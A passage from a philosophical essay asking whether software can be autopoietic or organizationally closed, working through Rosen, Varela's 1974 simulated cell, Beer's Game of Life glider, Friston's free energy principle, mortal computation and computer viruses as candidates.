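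A functionalist can object that the head is not the only maker, since the stored code determines what it writes. This disagreement is about physical causes, so no solution in the lambda calculus can settle it. The two memory routines that keep each other from fading have a better claim to closure than the three functions do, but this is because of how electric charge behaves in their chips, and the equations don't distinguish the two cases.

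Even if Rosen had been right that no program could fully describe closure, artificial systems might still have it. A colony of robots that built all its own replacements and factories would be closed to efficient causation, whatever programs the robots ran. By Rosen's argument, the colony would not count as a mechanism, even if every robot in it did. That result is strange, but it would not make the colony impossible to build.

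Rubin and colleagues now defend a more cautious version of Rosen's view. By "non-computable" they mean that no algorithm can exhaustively characterize the way an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, which doesn't rule out simulating an organism. If their point is only that describing this production doesn't carry it out, they are right, but this doesn't set organisms apart, since a description of rain doesn't produce rain either. If they mean that no algorithm can capture some fact about closure, they need an argument other than Rosen's proof, which doesn't show this.

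### Is agency beyond computation?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that the agency of organisms is not computational at all. They argue that an organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features, and it must pick out the few that matter before it can solve any problem. An algorithm, they say, works only within a frame that someone has already supplied, which fixes what can count as a problem or a solution.

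An algorithm could search for the relevant features, but it would first need to know where to search. Finding that out is another search problem, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. A programmer can't list the relevant features in advance either, because they change with the situation and have nothing in common. Organisms pick them out anyway, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't do this by following an algorithm.

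This argument from relevance does not depend on Rosen's theorem. Jaeger and colleagues bring in his metabolism-repair systems afterwards, to explain how an organism can have goals of its own, without which nothing would be relevant to it. They do attribute the non-algorithmic character of the process partly to its being "impredicative", which is open to the objection that impredicative systems can be computable.

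Jaeger and colleagues' regress argument has problems. A bacterium has receptors for certain chemicals because ancestors with those receptors survived, which stops the regress without a search through every feature of its pond. A program could also start with built-in sensitivities and revise them when they served it badly. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the program was still working within a frame that came from outside, but the bacterium didn't choose its receptors either. AI agents now turn vague requests into definite tasks and decide which files or facts are relevant. Jaeger and colleagues can call this mimicry, since they accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process, but then the difference can't lie in what the agents do.

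In their view, the difference is that an organism has goals of its own, because it manufactures itself and would die if it stopped, whereas the purposes of algorithms and machines come from outside. So their case against agency in software partly assumes that software can't maintain itself the way organisms do. If a program could, they would need another reason to deny that it had goals.

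## What do computer models of autopoiesis show?

Rosen's critics showed that a program can describe a closed loop. Other researchers have built small simulated worlds in which a self-producing system might form, break and repair itself. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) presented the first, a crude two-dimensional cell, to show autopoiesis in something simpler than any known organism.

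### A membrane on a grid

The cell lives on a rectangular grid. Each position is empty or holds a particle of substrate (the raw material), a catalyst or a link, the building block of membranes. At the start there are one or more catalysts, with substrate everywhere else. The program then applies four rules over and over:

1. **Movement.** Particles shift at random to neighbouring positions. Links and catalysts push substrate out of their way.
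2. **Production.** If two particles of substrate are next to a catalyst and next to each other, one becomes a link and the other disappears, leaving a hole. Each catalyst yields at most one link per step.
3. **Decay.** Every link has the same small chance of breaking down at each step.
4. **Bonding.** A link can bond with up to two neighbouring links, at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so links form chains. Bonded links can't move.

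Sometimes a chain of links closes into a ring with a catalyst inside. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and catalysts can't. The catalyst keeps making links from the substrate that enters, and these links collect inside the ring. When a link in the ring decays, a loose one may drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends. The ring thus holds in the catalyst and loose links needed to repair it.

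A simulated cell lasts only if it replaces the links in its boundary as fast as they decay. The boundary is a ring that needs about ten links to enclose any space, and Varela and colleagues report that cells are viable only if each link has less than about a 1% chance of decaying per step. At 1%, a ring of ten links loses at least one link in about 10% of steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). For a ring of twenty, the figure is about 18%, which limits how large a cell can grow.

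Varela and colleagues add that if every process stopped while a ring surrounded the catalyst, the result would be a crystal, not an autopoietic system. By this standard, a paused cell isn't autopoietic, even though all its parts are intact.

### The missing rule

More than twenty years later, McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm to rebuild the model and found significant discrepancies, including some between the published rules and the published results. The original FORTRAN program contained an interaction that no description of the model had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) call it chain-based bond inhibition and found that the model doesn't work without it.

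Loose links bond with one another as readily as with a broken membrane. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, explains that without an extra rule to prevent this, the links inside the cell tend to join up and so can't move. When the membrane breaks, there may be no loose link left to travel to the gap.

The missing rule prevents a loose link from bonding when it is next to a link that already has two bonds. In a small cell, most positions inside are next to the membrane, so the links there stay loose. Where the membrane breaks, the two exposed ends have only one bond each, so a loose link that reaches them can attach.

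This doesn't make the repair fake, because the rule includes nothing about gaps or how to fill them. But it shows how much the cell depends on its programmers, who could choose a chemistry in which membranes heal.

### Does the cell make its own parts?

Von Kamp denies that the original cell is autopoietic, partly because nothing in the model makes the catalyst, which never decays. An autopoietic network is supposed to produce its own components. Varela and colleagues had allowed for this case in their six-point test for autopoiesis, under which the network need not produce a component that is permanent and required for producing other components. Von Kamp thinks this exception contradicts the definition, which seems right, because the catalyst does the job of an enzyme but the cell never has to replace it.

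Von Kamp's other reason is that a broken ring isn't a boundary. The loose ends don't interact across the gap, and nothing guarantees that a link will ever fill it. Milan Zeleny, whose version of the model Boden accepted as autopoietic but not alive, presented these breaks as a merit. He described the cell as "pulsating" between rupture and closure, and compared this to the rhythms of living systems, among which he included societies. Von Kamp complains that Zeleny didn't notice the problem of the permanent catalyst. But von Kamp's objection to broken rings is too strict. Real cells survive small tears in their membranes if they reseal them quickly, and nobody thinks they stop being cells in the meantime.

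Von Kamp's extended model solves the problem of the catalyst. Its cells also make new catalysts, grow and divide, so von Kamp counts them as autopoietic. They still aren't alive on this account, because the particles are particles only when an observer interprets them that way.

Kliska and Nehaniv (2024), in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, also do without the membrane. Their simulation contains food particles, connectors and hubs, which drift in three dimensions and bond into branching structures with no inside. A hub turns two food particles into a connector and can use up two connectors to split into two hubs.

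Kliska and Nehaniv tested whether such a structure is an individual by putting two identical ones together and colouring the particles to track which belonged to which. They blocked one reaction pathway after another until the structures stayed distinct. A "metabolic boundary", a limit on which reactions can take place between the structures, keeps them separate. However, the distinct structures do less well in their environment than structures without such limits.

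These structures produce their own components within the simulation, including the hubs that act as catalysts, so they meet the definition better than the 1974 cell does. But the simulation objection still applies to them, because they are models of chemistry.

### The glider as a network

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, chose a world without any ready-made catalysts or membranes. His *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) began a long study of the glider, the small travelling pattern in the Game of Life. Each cell in this game is on or off and has eight neighbours. All cells update at once, by one rule:

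- An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.
- An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on.
- Every other cell is off at the next step.

A glider has five on cells, shown here as #:

```
Step 0      Step 1      Step 2      Step 3      Step 4
. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
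. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

At step 4, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The glider travels because some cells turn off while others turn on, though the cells themselves stay in place.

In Beer's analysis, the components are the states of cells. A glider has 22, from the five on cells and the seventeen off cells that touch them. The off cells are included because a glider can't keep its shape unless they are off, and the outer ones form its boundary. A process is an application of the update rule to a cell and its eight neighbours. It can turn the cell on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off.

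One process depends on another when the second produces a state that the first needs. At step 0, for example, the second cell in the bottom row is off but has three on neighbours above it, so it turns on. At step 1, that cell is one of the three on neighbours that turn on the first cell in the row above. The effects of interference also spread: if the top cell is turned off at step 0, the pattern becomes a motionless ring of six cells within three steps.

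Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, map all these dependences. A glider has sixteen possible configurations, because it has two basic shapes, each with a mirror image, and each of these can face four ways. The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but support none, and Beer and colleagues treat these as producing waste that the glider sheds as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network.

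### What a glider can survive

A glider's surroundings can disturb it. If one more cell is on at step 0, in the second row just beyond the diagram's right-hand edge, two extra cells turn on beside the glider and it is destroyed. An extra cell two rows below and two columns to the left of the glider's bottom-left cell makes no difference. Other disturbances change the glider into another of its sixteen configurations, which may change its direction. Beer and colleagues derive six classes of survivable disturbances from the network of processes.

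They also work out exactly which surroundings a glider survives and which destroy it. A glider and the two layers of cells around it occupy 78 cells, which have 2⁷⁸ possible arrangements, or about 3 × 10²³. Most contain no glider in the middle. Of those that do, well over 99% destroy it at the next step. That figure gives equal weight to every arrangement, including very crowded ones, so it makes gliders look more fragile than they usually are. In most of the random grids Beer studied, only about 3% of cells were on in the long run.

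The important result is that the limits on what a glider can survive are intrinsic. In many artificial life programs, a creature dies when some number falls below a limit that the programmer chose. A glider's limits follow from a rule about single cells, and nobody wrote any rule about gliders.

Gliders also form without anyone placing them on the grid. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer (2020) filled grids of 100 by 100 cells at random and counted the gliders over time. If each cell has a probability *p* of being on, the chance of finding a glider at a given place is 16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷. This chance is highest when *p* is about 0.23, which gives only about one glider per grid, and the surroundings destroy nearly all of them immediately. But new gliders soon form from other patterns. For a wide range of starting densities, the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps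 and then declines over thousands more.

### Three kinds of fragility

The glider can clearly be destroyed, but theorists who require precariousness may require more than that. Beer and Di Paolo use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

*Systemic* fragility belongs to the glider as a whole. After a collision the glider no longer exists, but the cells that made it up are still there and still updating. The glider can be fragile in this way only because it emerges from something more basic, into which it can dissolve.

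*Processual* fragility is a property of the individual processes. The bottom cell turns on at step 1 only because three neighbours are on, and those neighbours are on because of earlier processes. Without the rest of the network, this process wouldn't happen, but the cell would still exist and be able to turn on, because the modeller built it into the grid.

Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of physical things to run down unless energy flows through them. The standard Game of Life has no energy or heat, so a modeller would have to add something before a glider could be fragile in this way. An isolated on cell turns off only because of the game's rule, and a rule that kept isolated cells on forever would be just as easy to program. So the glider lacks the intrinsic instability that Bich and Arnellos ask for. The chip that stores the grid is thermodynamically fragile, but nothing a glider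 does helps maintain the chip.

### Is the glider's closure trivial?

None of these modellers has to call a program alive. Maturana and Varela counted an autopoietic system as living only if it exists in physical space, and Beer, who describes the glider as a toy model, applies the same restriction.

The glider's closure is harder to deny. Its processes depend on one another, and an investigator can test this by interfering with them. The simulation objection doesn't apply, because a glider isn't a model of anything else, and its "on" cells really do what "on" cells do in the Game of Life.

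The result extends beyond one rule. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, Gaul (2025) extends the theory to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which each cell responds to a larger square of neighbours, and to RealLife, a version in continuous space. Gaul finds evidence that the analysis of Larger than Life converges on that of RealLife.

But Gaul also applies the theory to much less active patterns than gliders, such as the block, a two-by-two square of on cells that never changes. Each cell in the block stays on because it has three on neighbours. If someone turns one cell off, it still has three on neighbours and comes back on at the next step. If someone turns two off, the remaining pair vanishes. So the block maintains itself, repairs minor damage and is destroyed by major damage, even though it is static when undisturbed. This is much like the settled grid that Di Paolo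 and Thompson used to show that closure alone is too easy to achieve.

The glider therefore shows that closure can occur in software, but also that this kind of closure is not very significant. Its claim to closure of constraints is weaker, because that requires a mix of faster and slower time scales, and every process in a glider takes exactly one step. A glider also has little of the differentiation that separates a living cell from a candle flame. Its grid cells all follow the same rule, and no part specializes in repair or storage.

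### Numbers that update themselves

A recent proposal requires even less of an autopoietic system than the glider provides. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) presents a system called Minary as a candidate for the first formally provable autopoietic building block for software. Minary has a panel of evaluators, each with fixed competences and a set of adjustable numbers. In each round, the evaluators respond to random signals, and the program then changes each evaluator's adjustable numbers according to how far its response was from the panel's average.

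Each signal affects all the evaluators equally, so it cancels out when the program compares each evaluator with the average. Connor and Defant prove this and conclude that "the system produces itself", because the adjustments come entirely from its internal dynamics.

The proof shows that the signals don't control the adjustments, but that doesn't establish self-production. In the simplest case, two evaluators have competences of 0.9 and 0.5 on a single topic, and their adjustments settle at +0.1 and −0.1 whatever values they start with. If someone erased the adjustments, the same values would come back. More generally, Connor and Defant prove that the adjustments always converge on the same long-run distribution. The evaluators and the update rule therefore produce the adjustments, but closure would also require the adjustments to help produce the evaluators and the rule, which they don't.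 The adjustments aren't precarious either, since they would stay in memory if the updates stopped.

Connor and Defant anticipate the objection that changing numbers isn't like making proteins. They reply that a program's components are its states, and that requiring it to produce code or hardware would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition. Requiring code would not rule it out, because compilers and Tierra's programs already produce code. Their point about hardware is more serious, because no running program in any of these models makes the machine it runs on.

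### Who maintains the grid and its rules?

The closure check makes the pattern plain.

| Candidate | What it depends on | What it produces or repairs | What would decay without its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1974 cell | Membrane, loose links, catalyst; also substrate, grid and rules | Membrane and loose links | Membrane and loose links |
| Kliska and Nehaniv's structures | Hubs and connectors; also food particles and the simulation's physics | Hubs and connectors | Hubs and connectors |
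| Glider | Its 22 cell states; also suitable surroundings, grid and rule | The cell states of the next step | The pattern of on cells |
| Minary | Adjustments, evaluators; also signals and the update rule | Adjustments | Nothing |

The rules appear in the second column of every row and never in the third. A functionalist can answer that this is not a defect, because a bacterium doesn't maintain the laws of physics either. Beer treats the Game of Life as a kind of physics with its own artificial chemistry. In that world the update rule resembles a physical law because it applies everywhere, never degrades, and can't be broken by any pattern.

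The comparison works well for the Game of Life as mathematics, but a mathematical glider is an abstract object, so Olson's point that patterns don't change applies to it. A glider on an actual computer can decay, but there the rule isn't a law, because a processor carries it out by reading the states of the neighbours, counting them and writing the result. The processor is therefore a constraint on this activity, and like other constraints it eventually wears out. As far as anyone knows, no such machinery carries out the laws of physics.

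Playing the Game of Life by hand, with counters on a board, shows the difference. At each step of the glider's cycle, the player removes two counters and puts down two others. If the player goes to lunch, the glider neither moves nor falls apart. The laws of physics still act on the counters during lunch, but the rule of the game has no effect until the player comes back to apply it.

*Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) discusses a related objection from Moreno's group, who argue that the material structures supporting a simulation are passive, so a designer always has to put in more complexity than the system generates. Molecules, by contrast, interact because of what they are made of. Froese and Di Paolo accept this as a reason not to expect actual living systems from such methods, but argue that a model can still teach us something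 even if it lacks essential features of life.

However, the Game of Life doesn't need passive parts. It could run on a board of small magnetic switches that flip one another according to Conway's rule, with no processor or player. The rule would then follow from the physics of the switches, and a glider would be a pattern in a material, rebuilding its own shape as it moved. The glider wouldn't make the switches, just as a bacterium doesn't make atoms. This glider would have a better claim to closure than one on an ordinary computer, although neither involves any biochemistry.

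The glider on the switchboard would still lack basic autonomy, because the switches need energy to flip and the glider would do nothing to capture it. A bacterium arranges atoms into the pumps and catalysts that supply its energy. The glider couldn't make such parts, because it can only arrange switches into another glider.

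## Does the free energy principle make self-organization independent of what a system is made of?

Beer could identify a glider's exact boundary because the Game of Life has one simple rule. The free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, offers a way to draw a boundary around almost anything, whatever it is made of. Friston argues that anything that keeps such a boundary will look as if it is acting to preserve itself. If that were enough for organizational autonomy, a program could have it as easily as a bacterium. But this criterion would be too broad, because a pebble could meet it too.

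### A boundary made of probabilities

The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside a system statistically independent of what is outside. If *I* stands for the internal variables, *E* for the external ones and *B* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(*I*, *E* | *B*) = *p*(*I* | *B*) × *p*(*E* | *B*)

In other words, someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, or the reverse.

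Friston divides the Markov blanket into sensory and active states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. Internal states don't act directly on sensory states, and external states don't act directly on active states. In a cell, the surface of the membrane could supply the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath it could supply the active states.

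A simplified bacterium, for example, has four variables: sugar in the water (external), a receptor on the cell's surface (sensory), a chemical signal inside the cell (internal) and a tail that drives the cell forward (active). Suppose sugar is present half the time, and the receptor matches the sugar, the signal matches the receptor, and the tail matches the signal, each 90% of the time. These figures describe a single moment, before any swimming changes the amount of sugar.

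- An observer who knows only that sugar is present can put the chance of a high signal at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If sugar is absent, the chance is 0.18. So the inside and the outside are correlated.
- An observer who knows that the receptor is on and the tail is running can put the chance of a high signal at 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988, whether or not there is sugar.

Given the same receptor and tail, the chance of sugar is 0.9, so the chance of sugar and a high signal together is 0.988 × 0.9 ≈ 0.889, as the formula requires.

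### Why persistence looks like inference

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Over a long enough period, the system spends a stable share of its time in each of its possible states. An observer can treat these shares as probabilities.
2. Random disturbances keep scattering the system, so it can have this stable pattern only if it tends to drift back towards its more probable states.
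3. The blanket prevents the internal and active states from responding directly to anything outside. On average they still drift towards states that fit what is outside, as if they knew what was there.
4. An observer can therefore treat the internal states as encoding a guess about the outside, and describe the drift as a reduction in a quantity called free energy.

With *s*, *a*, *r* and *e* for the sensory, active, internal and external states, the formula is

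*F*(*s*, *a*, *r*) = −ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *r* | *m*) + *D*ₖₗ[*q*(*e* | *r*) ‖ *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*)]

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, explain its terms:

- −ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *r* | *m*) is "surprise", which is high when a state is improbable for a system of kind *m*. A fish on dry land is in a surprising state, whatever the fish feels about it.
- *q*(*e* | *r*) is the guess about the outside that the internal states encode.
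- *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*) is the best guess that the state of the blanket allows.
- *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two guesses are. It is zero if they agree and can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

The bacterium's receptor is on half the time, so if we count only the receptor, the surprise when it is on is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. When the receptor is on, the best guess is a 90% chance of sugar. If the cell's internal state encodes 90%, the divergence is zero and *F* is 0.69. If it encodes 50%, the divergence is 0.51 and *F* rises to 1.20. In active inference, a system lowers *F* both by changing its internal states to improve the guess, which Kirchhoff and colleagues call perception, and by acting so that it ends up in less surprising states.

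This free energy is a measure of information, not the energy a cell uses to build proteins. A system could keep it low without capturing fuel or repairing its parts. Friston also writes only that systems "appear to" minimize it, and calls the resulting self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

### A simulated soup

Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated primordial soup of 128 particles, which he compared to large molecules. Each particle had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" values that fluctuated chaotically. Nearby particles influenced one another's values, except that a random third of the particles could not influence the values of others. Particles repelled each other strongly at short range and attracted each other weakly when their values were in step. Another force pulled all the particles towards the centre.

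After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston looked for a blanket:

1. He recorded which particles had interacted during the last 256 seconds.
2. From this record he scored how strongly each particle belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and he defined the eight with the highest scores as internal.
3. He assigned to the blanket any other particle that influenced one of the eight, came under the influence of one, or influenced something that one of them also influenced.
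4. He classed blanket particles as sensory if external particles influenced them and as active if not.

The eight internal particles turned out to sit close together, with the blanket around them and 82 external particles beyond it.

Friston then tested whether activity in the internal particles could predict the movements of the external ones. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed data, and he puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. This is good evidence of a statistical link, but the link is a modest kind of inference. Friston compares it to pendulum clocks synchronizing, and he notes that the internal particles might be causing the external movements as well as predicting them.

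Finally, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical values. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while an undisturbed one held together. He calls this autopoiesis. The arrangement depends on the particles' activity, but the same 128 particles are present throughout, and none decays or makes another. The 1974 model cell replaced the links in its membrane, whereas the soup only keeps existing particles in place.

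### From pendulums to planning

Friston concludes that carbon-based life has no special role in his treatment. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this breadth but think it makes the principle too weak to define autonomy by itself. Their example is two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. The beam is a Markov blanket, because an observer who knows its motion learns nothing further about one pendulum from the other. Each clock can therefore count as inferring the state of the other, which Kirchhoff and colleagues call *mere* active inference.

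Kirchhoff and colleagues reserve autonomy for systems capable of *adaptive* active inference, which compare possible actions by the free energy they expect from each. To do this, a system needs a model of the future. For example, an animal that can't swim has to keep away from a riverbank without first falling in to find out what happens. Kirchhoff and colleagues also treat the Markov blanket as a statistical version of organizational closure, the mutual dependence among a system's processes.

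The free energy principle looks like the account of autonomy that a functionalist needs, because it defines a system's boundary by probabilities and adaptive behaviour by a model of the future, without reference to metabolism. In a program that steers a delivery robot, for example, the sensor readings are sensory states, the motor commands are active states, and the other variables are internal states, while the street is external. If the program predicts where each route would lead and avoids kerbs and flat batteries, it seems to meet the standard for adaptive behaviour, although it makes none of its own parts.

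The program's Markov blanket does not fully separate it from its surroundings, because a power cut or a burst of radiation can change the program's variables without passing through its sensor readings. An investigator could restore the blanket by redrawing it around the chip and its power supply, but it would then enclose a computer, not just a program.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, offers a harder case, the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity network at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and can order a power station to release water from a mountain reservoir. It also needs electricity, so if it failed badly enough, its backup generators would eventually run out and it would stop working. But its wires and transistors would survive, and it could start again when the power returned, whereas a cell without energy breaks down beyond repair. Nave concludes that the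 free energy principle doesn't distinguish a mechanism that keeps something stable from an agent that produces itself. According to the summary on New Books Network's interview page, her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, also argues that the framework is inadequate for organisms because they are inherently unstable.

Nave is right about the control centre, but instability alone doesn't distinguish organisms from software. The two memory routines would also be unrecoverable after a power cut, even though they do nothing to rebuild their chip.

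### Pebbles and beaches

The pebble objection is that if the free energy principle is as general as Friston claims, it also applies to a pebble. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, work through a version in which the pebble's sensory states are surface molecules that respond to outside pressure and temperature. A neighbouring layer supplies the active states, through which the pebble releases heat, and the remaining molecules are internal. By Friston's reasoning, the pebble then appears to minimize free energy and infer what surrounds it.

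A defender can reply that an organism's internal states vary far more than a pebble's, but this is only a difference of degree. Van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a whole shingle beach also has a Markov blanket, and its pebbles shift with every wave. A large enough beach could have as much internal variety as a bacterium.

Another reply is to require a steady state that lasts only through exchange with the surroundings. A pebble fails this test because it would remain a pebble in a sealed box. But some lifeless systems, such as convection cells, pass.

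Van Es and Kirchhoff therefore try to build closure and precariousness into the principle. They give each process in a network its own blanket and treat one process's support for another as tight statistical coupling. They find two problems. First, coupling runs both ways and can be harmful, whereas one process can support another without getting anything back. Second, their account implies that if any process stopped, the processes it supports would enter surprising states and stop too, until the whole network had stopped, but real organisms often survive the loss of one support because they have others. In his thesis, *Tools for Thought*, van Es (2021) concludes that the formalism does not capture precariousness.

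Adaptive active inference would exclude the pebble and the beach only because they don't plan, so it would still include the delivery robot. Excluding the robot because it doesn't maintain itself requires borrowing the idea of closure from elsewhere, and closure is then what separates organisms from pebbles.

### The cat and the burglar alarm

Markov blankets come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on reasoning under uncertainty, where they did not represent physical boundaries. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of Pearl's examples. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house, and either the movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. By the standard definition, the Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Once an investigator knows about all four, nothing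 else in the model gives further information about the movement. The cat and the surge belong to the blanket even though they are not part of a physical boundary around the movement.

Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets", and use "Friston blankets" when theorists treat them as real boundaries between agents and their surroundings. They argue that moving from the first to the second requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that a sharp distinction overlooks a continuum of interpretations between the two.

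That may be the best way to think about cells, whose membranes are real barriers that a statistical blanket could match closely. It helps less with programs, because an investigator can draw one blanket around a program's variables, another around the chip and a third around the whole computer. Closure is causal, whereas *As One and Many* (2025), a more recent paper on active inference, describes the separation that a blanket creates as statistical and not necessarily causal.

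### Persistence without production

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object in *Laying down a forking path* that staying in one piece isn't enough for autopoiesis. A crystal organizes itself as it forms in a solution and may last for centuries, but it doesn't keep producing itself. They add that it is unclear how other processes in Friston's systems produce the Markov blanket, which seems to be assumed.

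They also argue that a Markov blanket is not the same as closure. A closed network can interact with its surroundings without going through any sensory state, as when gravity or radiation acts on the inside of a cell. A cell's membrane is also one of the parts that the network makes and uses, so it isn't at the network's edge in terms of organization.

Friston denies that a candle flame can have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Yet Mossio and his colleagues credit the flame with a minimal kind of closure. A pebble has a blanket but no closure, since neither the river that moves it nor the stones that grind it depend on the pebble. If these descriptions of the flame and the pebble are right, neither property implies the other.

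Di Paolo and colleagues also object that Friston's 2013 argument assumes a system settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities, whereas organisms develop and change what they can do. For example, a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't return to its usual states. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) similarly hold that disorganization lets living systems reorganize in ways that nobody could specify in advance.

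Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, answers that newer versions of the principle describe whole paths through a system's possible states and don't need a steady state. He also suggests using the principle to model autopoiesis, not to define life. This answers the complaint about time fairly well, and Di Paolo and colleagues never claimed to have proved that the two theories can't be reconciled. But it doesn't address production, because if the principle is a tool for modelling self-producing systems, a program that fits the model needn't produce itself, just as a pebble that fits it isn't alive.

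### Does the wiring matter?

Some supporters of the principle add a physical condition. Wiese and Friston (2021) distinguish computational systems that merely simulate conscious beings from systems that are conscious themselves. The philosopher Wanja Wiese has since looked for the difference in how a computer's parts affect one another. A conventional computer loads data from memory, processes it in a central unit and stores it again, whereas the brain has no such separation (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2024). Wiese suggests that this difference could matter for consciousness. Consciousness is a separate question from self-maintenance, but the same difference affects any system that a computer simulates.

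In Friston's simulated soup of 128 particles, an external particle can influence an internal one only through the Markov blanket. In the computer that runs the simulation, the values for all the particles sit in memory, and the processor fetches them and writes back the results. The values have the right statistics for a blanket, but the physical influences between memory cells don't have to pass through the cells that hold the blanket's values.

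The two memory routines have the same problem, because each preserves the other only through the processor. Critics can therefore use Wiese's condition to state more precisely their complaint that the processor does everything attributed to the software.

Wiese's condition doesn't support the material claim, however, because it concerns how parts influence one another, not where they come from. A chip that stored and processed data in the same components could meet the condition without ever repairing itself, and so could the board of magnetic switches. The self-building robot colony would fail it if its robots contained ordinary computers. Wiese accepts that artificial systems could in principle meet the condition.

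### Programs that die with their hardware

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed tying programs more closely to the machines that run them, an approach he called "mortal computation". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) contrasts it with the "immortal" computation of ordinary computers. In those, every chip of a given type carries out the same standard list of operations, called an instruction set, in the same way, so a program can outlive any particular chip. In mortal computation, what a system learns is useful only on the hardware where it learned it, so in Hinton's words, "it dies with the hardware".

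Suppose a network has to pass a signal along a connection at its original strength, but on one chip the connection amplifies signals by a factor of 1.25. Learning might arrive at a setting of 0.8, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. On another chip, where the same connection halves signals, that setting would pass the signal at 0.4 of its original strength. With millions of connections, each different on every chip, copying the settings to a new chip would be useless.

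*Mortal Computation* (2023) uses the free energy principle to define a mortal computer. Such a computer must infer, learn and undergo selection through processes that the principle describes, and its designers must develop its software and hardware together. On this definition, the software has no meaning apart from the hardware that runs it, and there must be a feedback loop between the two because the material limits the forms that the system can take.

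Mortal computation undermines the assumption that a program is always a pattern that could move to another machine. It also answers Olson's question about what a computer-generated organism would be made of, since the program would belong to one particular chip. But a program can depend on its chip without helping to maintain it. The feedback loop in the 2023 definition would bring a mortal computer closer to organizational autonomy if it included repairing the hardware, but not if it only adjusted the hardware's settings.

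A mortal program does not have to be precarious either. If its chip holds its settings without power, the program could sit unused for years without any upkeep and then resume. In the robot colony, the programs could be ordinary ones that any robot could copy, which would make them immortal in Hinton's sense, but the colony would still have to keep rebuilding itself to survive.

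## Have computer viruses, digital organisms or self-repairing computer systems maintained themselves?

Mortal computers and self-building robot colonies are still largely ideas, but for more than forty years programmers have been writing software that spreads, evolves or repairs faults. Computer viruses, digital organisms and self-managing computer systems all maintain something without constant human help. The closure check can show what each one maintains and whether that includes anything the software itself depends on.

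### Computer viruses

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs, and running one of those programs may create further copies. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, asks whether viruses are alive. He checks them against nine properties of life that Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin proposed in an essay on artificial life.

| Property | Spafford's assessment of viruses |
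|---|---|
| Being a pattern, not a particular object | Nearly met, by patterns of electrical and magnetic states |
| Self-reproduction | Apparently met, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | Met, since the code is the template for new copies |
| Metabolism | Not met, since the computer spends the energy, and would spend as much on a game |
| Functional interaction with surroundings | Met |
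| Interdependent parts | Met, but a virus works again if someone takes it apart and reassembles it |
| Stability when surroundings change | Met |
| Evolution | Not met, since programmers make the changes |
| Growth | Met, as an increase in numbers |

Spafford concludes that computer viruses are not alive, and that nobody could make them alive without drastically changing the definition of life. He compares a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine from the blueprints and then use it to copy them, but the blueprints would not be doing the copying. DNA also needs machinery to copy it, but unlike a computer virus's code, it specifies that machinery.

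Copying is different from self-production, which keeps one thing going by replacing its parts. An ordinary computer virus may make thousands of copies of itself without ever repairing a damaged instruction in its own code. A mule usually can't reproduce, but it rebuilds its tissues all its life.

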